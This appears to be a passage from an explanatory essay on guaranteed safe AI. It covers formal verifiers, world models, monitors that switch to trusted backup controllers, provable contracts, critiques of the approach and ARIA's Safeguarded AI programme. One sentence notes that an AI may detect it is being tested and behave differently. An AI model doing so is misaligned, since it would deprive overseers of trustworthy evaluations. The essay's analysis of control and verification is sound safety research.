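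Prose has no exact meaning for a checker to compare. Advice is harder still, because there is usually no original to compare it with. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts, so the checker would need a detailed model of the world. A rule against advice that the system believes to be harmful would need less knowledge of the world, but it would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. Saying nothing is not always a harmless fallback, for instance when somebody asks what to do about a gas leak.

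### When the fallback has to act

Control engineers pair an untrusted controller with a simple, trusted backup and a monitor that switches between them. They need the backup because a drone heading for a wall has to change course, whereas a program can keep its old code when a checker rejects an optimization. Reinforcement learning uses a similar device called a shield, which blocks any action after which the agent could no longer be guaranteed to stay safe, according to a model of its surroundings.

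Suppose a drone flies at 6 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and is 12 metres from a wall. It needs 6² / (2 × 2) = 9 metres to stop. If the monitor checks once a second, it must hand over to the backup immediately, even though the untrusted controller might be about to turn away, because one more second at this speed would leave only 6 metres. If the controller would have turned in time, the intervention is a false rejection.

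SOTER, a framework for programming robots that Ankush Desai and colleagues presented in 2019, uses this arrangement. In one experiment, a drone flew a circuit between four points. The fast, untrusted controller alone took 10 seconds but could hit obstacles, while the safe controller alone took 24. With SOTER switching between them, the circuit took 14 seconds, which was 40% longer than with the untrusted controller and 42% less time than with the safe one. Some of the untrusted controller's four-second advantage over SOTER could not have been achieved safely, as with the speed gained from an incorrect program rewrite.

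The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the drone and its surroundings. If a gust of wind lengthens the braking distance to 13 metres, the drone hits the wall even though the monitor's calculation is valid.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose requiring powerful AI systems, even ones nobody understands, to prove to a checker that their recommended actions are safe before anyone carries them out. No system can prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is, so the check would work whether or not the AI shared human goals.

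Tegmark and Omohundro propose building such checks into hardware through "provable contracts", which physically prevent a device from acting until secure hardware has confirmed that the action meets a formal rule. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus by drone. Under their proposal, the design software, the processors it runs on, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack would have to get past all of them.

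Dalrymple and colleagues turn this idea into a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability of a violation. The framework does not restrict how developers build the AI, so the proposer also stays outside the trusted computing base here.

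Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for the world model, the specification and the verifier. The weakest world models include a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Causal models that experts have fully audited are stronger, and models proved to be valid simplifications of the laws of physics are stronger still. Specifications range from human judges' intuitions to a complete statement of everything people want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. For strong guarantees, they require at least a test method whose remaining gaps in coverage can be measured after a finite time.

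They argue against relying on tests alone because the world changes in response to the system. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. But other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. An AI may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which is hard to rule out by testing.

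### Can a world model serve as the specification?

In program optimization, the original program is the specification, so it can't be wrong about the behaviour to be preserved. A verifier that relies on a world model has no such guarantee, because the model may be inaccurate. A proof can then be correct for the model but fail to hold in the real world, just as a theorem about unbounded integers may not hold for code whose integers overflow.

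*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) bases the main objection on this point. When the rover Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had formally verified properties of its software, but the proofs did not cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor in the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have lowered the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%. Companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars, which also have no formal guarantee that they won't crash.

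Dickson argues that the most serious threats are much harder to model than a landing. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body's roughly 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one especially simple cell. The simulation of a body would also need its starting state. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

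Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but doubts that developers could do so as an alternative to building generally capable AI, because unrestricted systems would outcompete the restricted ones.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), had earlier warned that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics next changes. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that today's theories are reliable under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. They accept that physics alone isn't enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on facts about human cells, which researchers have to learn from data.

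They answer the wider objection by proposing that a world model include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved an action plan safe for n steps. The probability that the plan is safe in reality is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Such a guarantee can be useful for a short task but nearly useless for a system that runs for years. It also requires a trustworthy value for ε, which has to come from evidence about the world.

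No readable model can predict people's behaviour accurately, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for each one. This avoids the need for accurate prediction but reduces performance. For example, a car that must allow for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment can never drive past one at normal speed.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would have to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This shows at most that such a model could exist inside an AI, not that people could read and audit it, and they expect accuracy and readability to conflict in some cases. A guarantee also has to cover every plan that the checker might accept, whereas an attacker needs only one plan that works.

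A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that it criticizes a broader proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. The near-term examples in that proposal include DNA synthesizers that provably cannot produce certain pathogens and computers that nobody can log in to without valid credentials. Neither requires simulating a human body. A synthesizer could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences. This task has an exact relation and a check that takes little compute, and refusing an order does little harm. But the guarantee would cover only the listed sequences, so a new pathogen would pass.

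Advocates also point out that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, rather than having to verify only what already exists. This helps protect a system against attack, but is less useful for proving that the system will never harm anything else. Even proving that a program won't trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server would require an exact description of that server and of every other system the program might contact.

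The dispute is partly about scope. Dickson's evidence is convincing against guarantees about health, public opinion or other open-ended effects, at least in the near term, but weaker against narrow guarantees for devices whose dangerous behaviour people can describe exactly.

### From gatekeeper to firewall

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

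ARIA has since cancelled the programme's plan for a dedicated team to develop the necessary machine-learning abilities, and moved the team's £18 million into tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than expected, which made such a team seem much less valuable.

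In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. It still plans to work on physical systems later, including controllers with a monitor and a backup. Nobody has to trust the AI agents' proofs, but Ammann lists as an open question how much the approach still depends on the agents being aligned and reliable.

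In December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. Results from HACMS, an earlier American programme, support this choice. Its formally verified components, such as the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including attacks on a helicopter that can carry a crew.

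A firewall meets most of the conditions that made checking practical for compilers and circuits, since it runs in software with an exact meaning and its inputs and outputs are packets. It has no original version that defines which packets should pass, so people have to write that specification. Its fallback also needs care, because blocking every doubtful packet could cut off a power station that depends on the connection.
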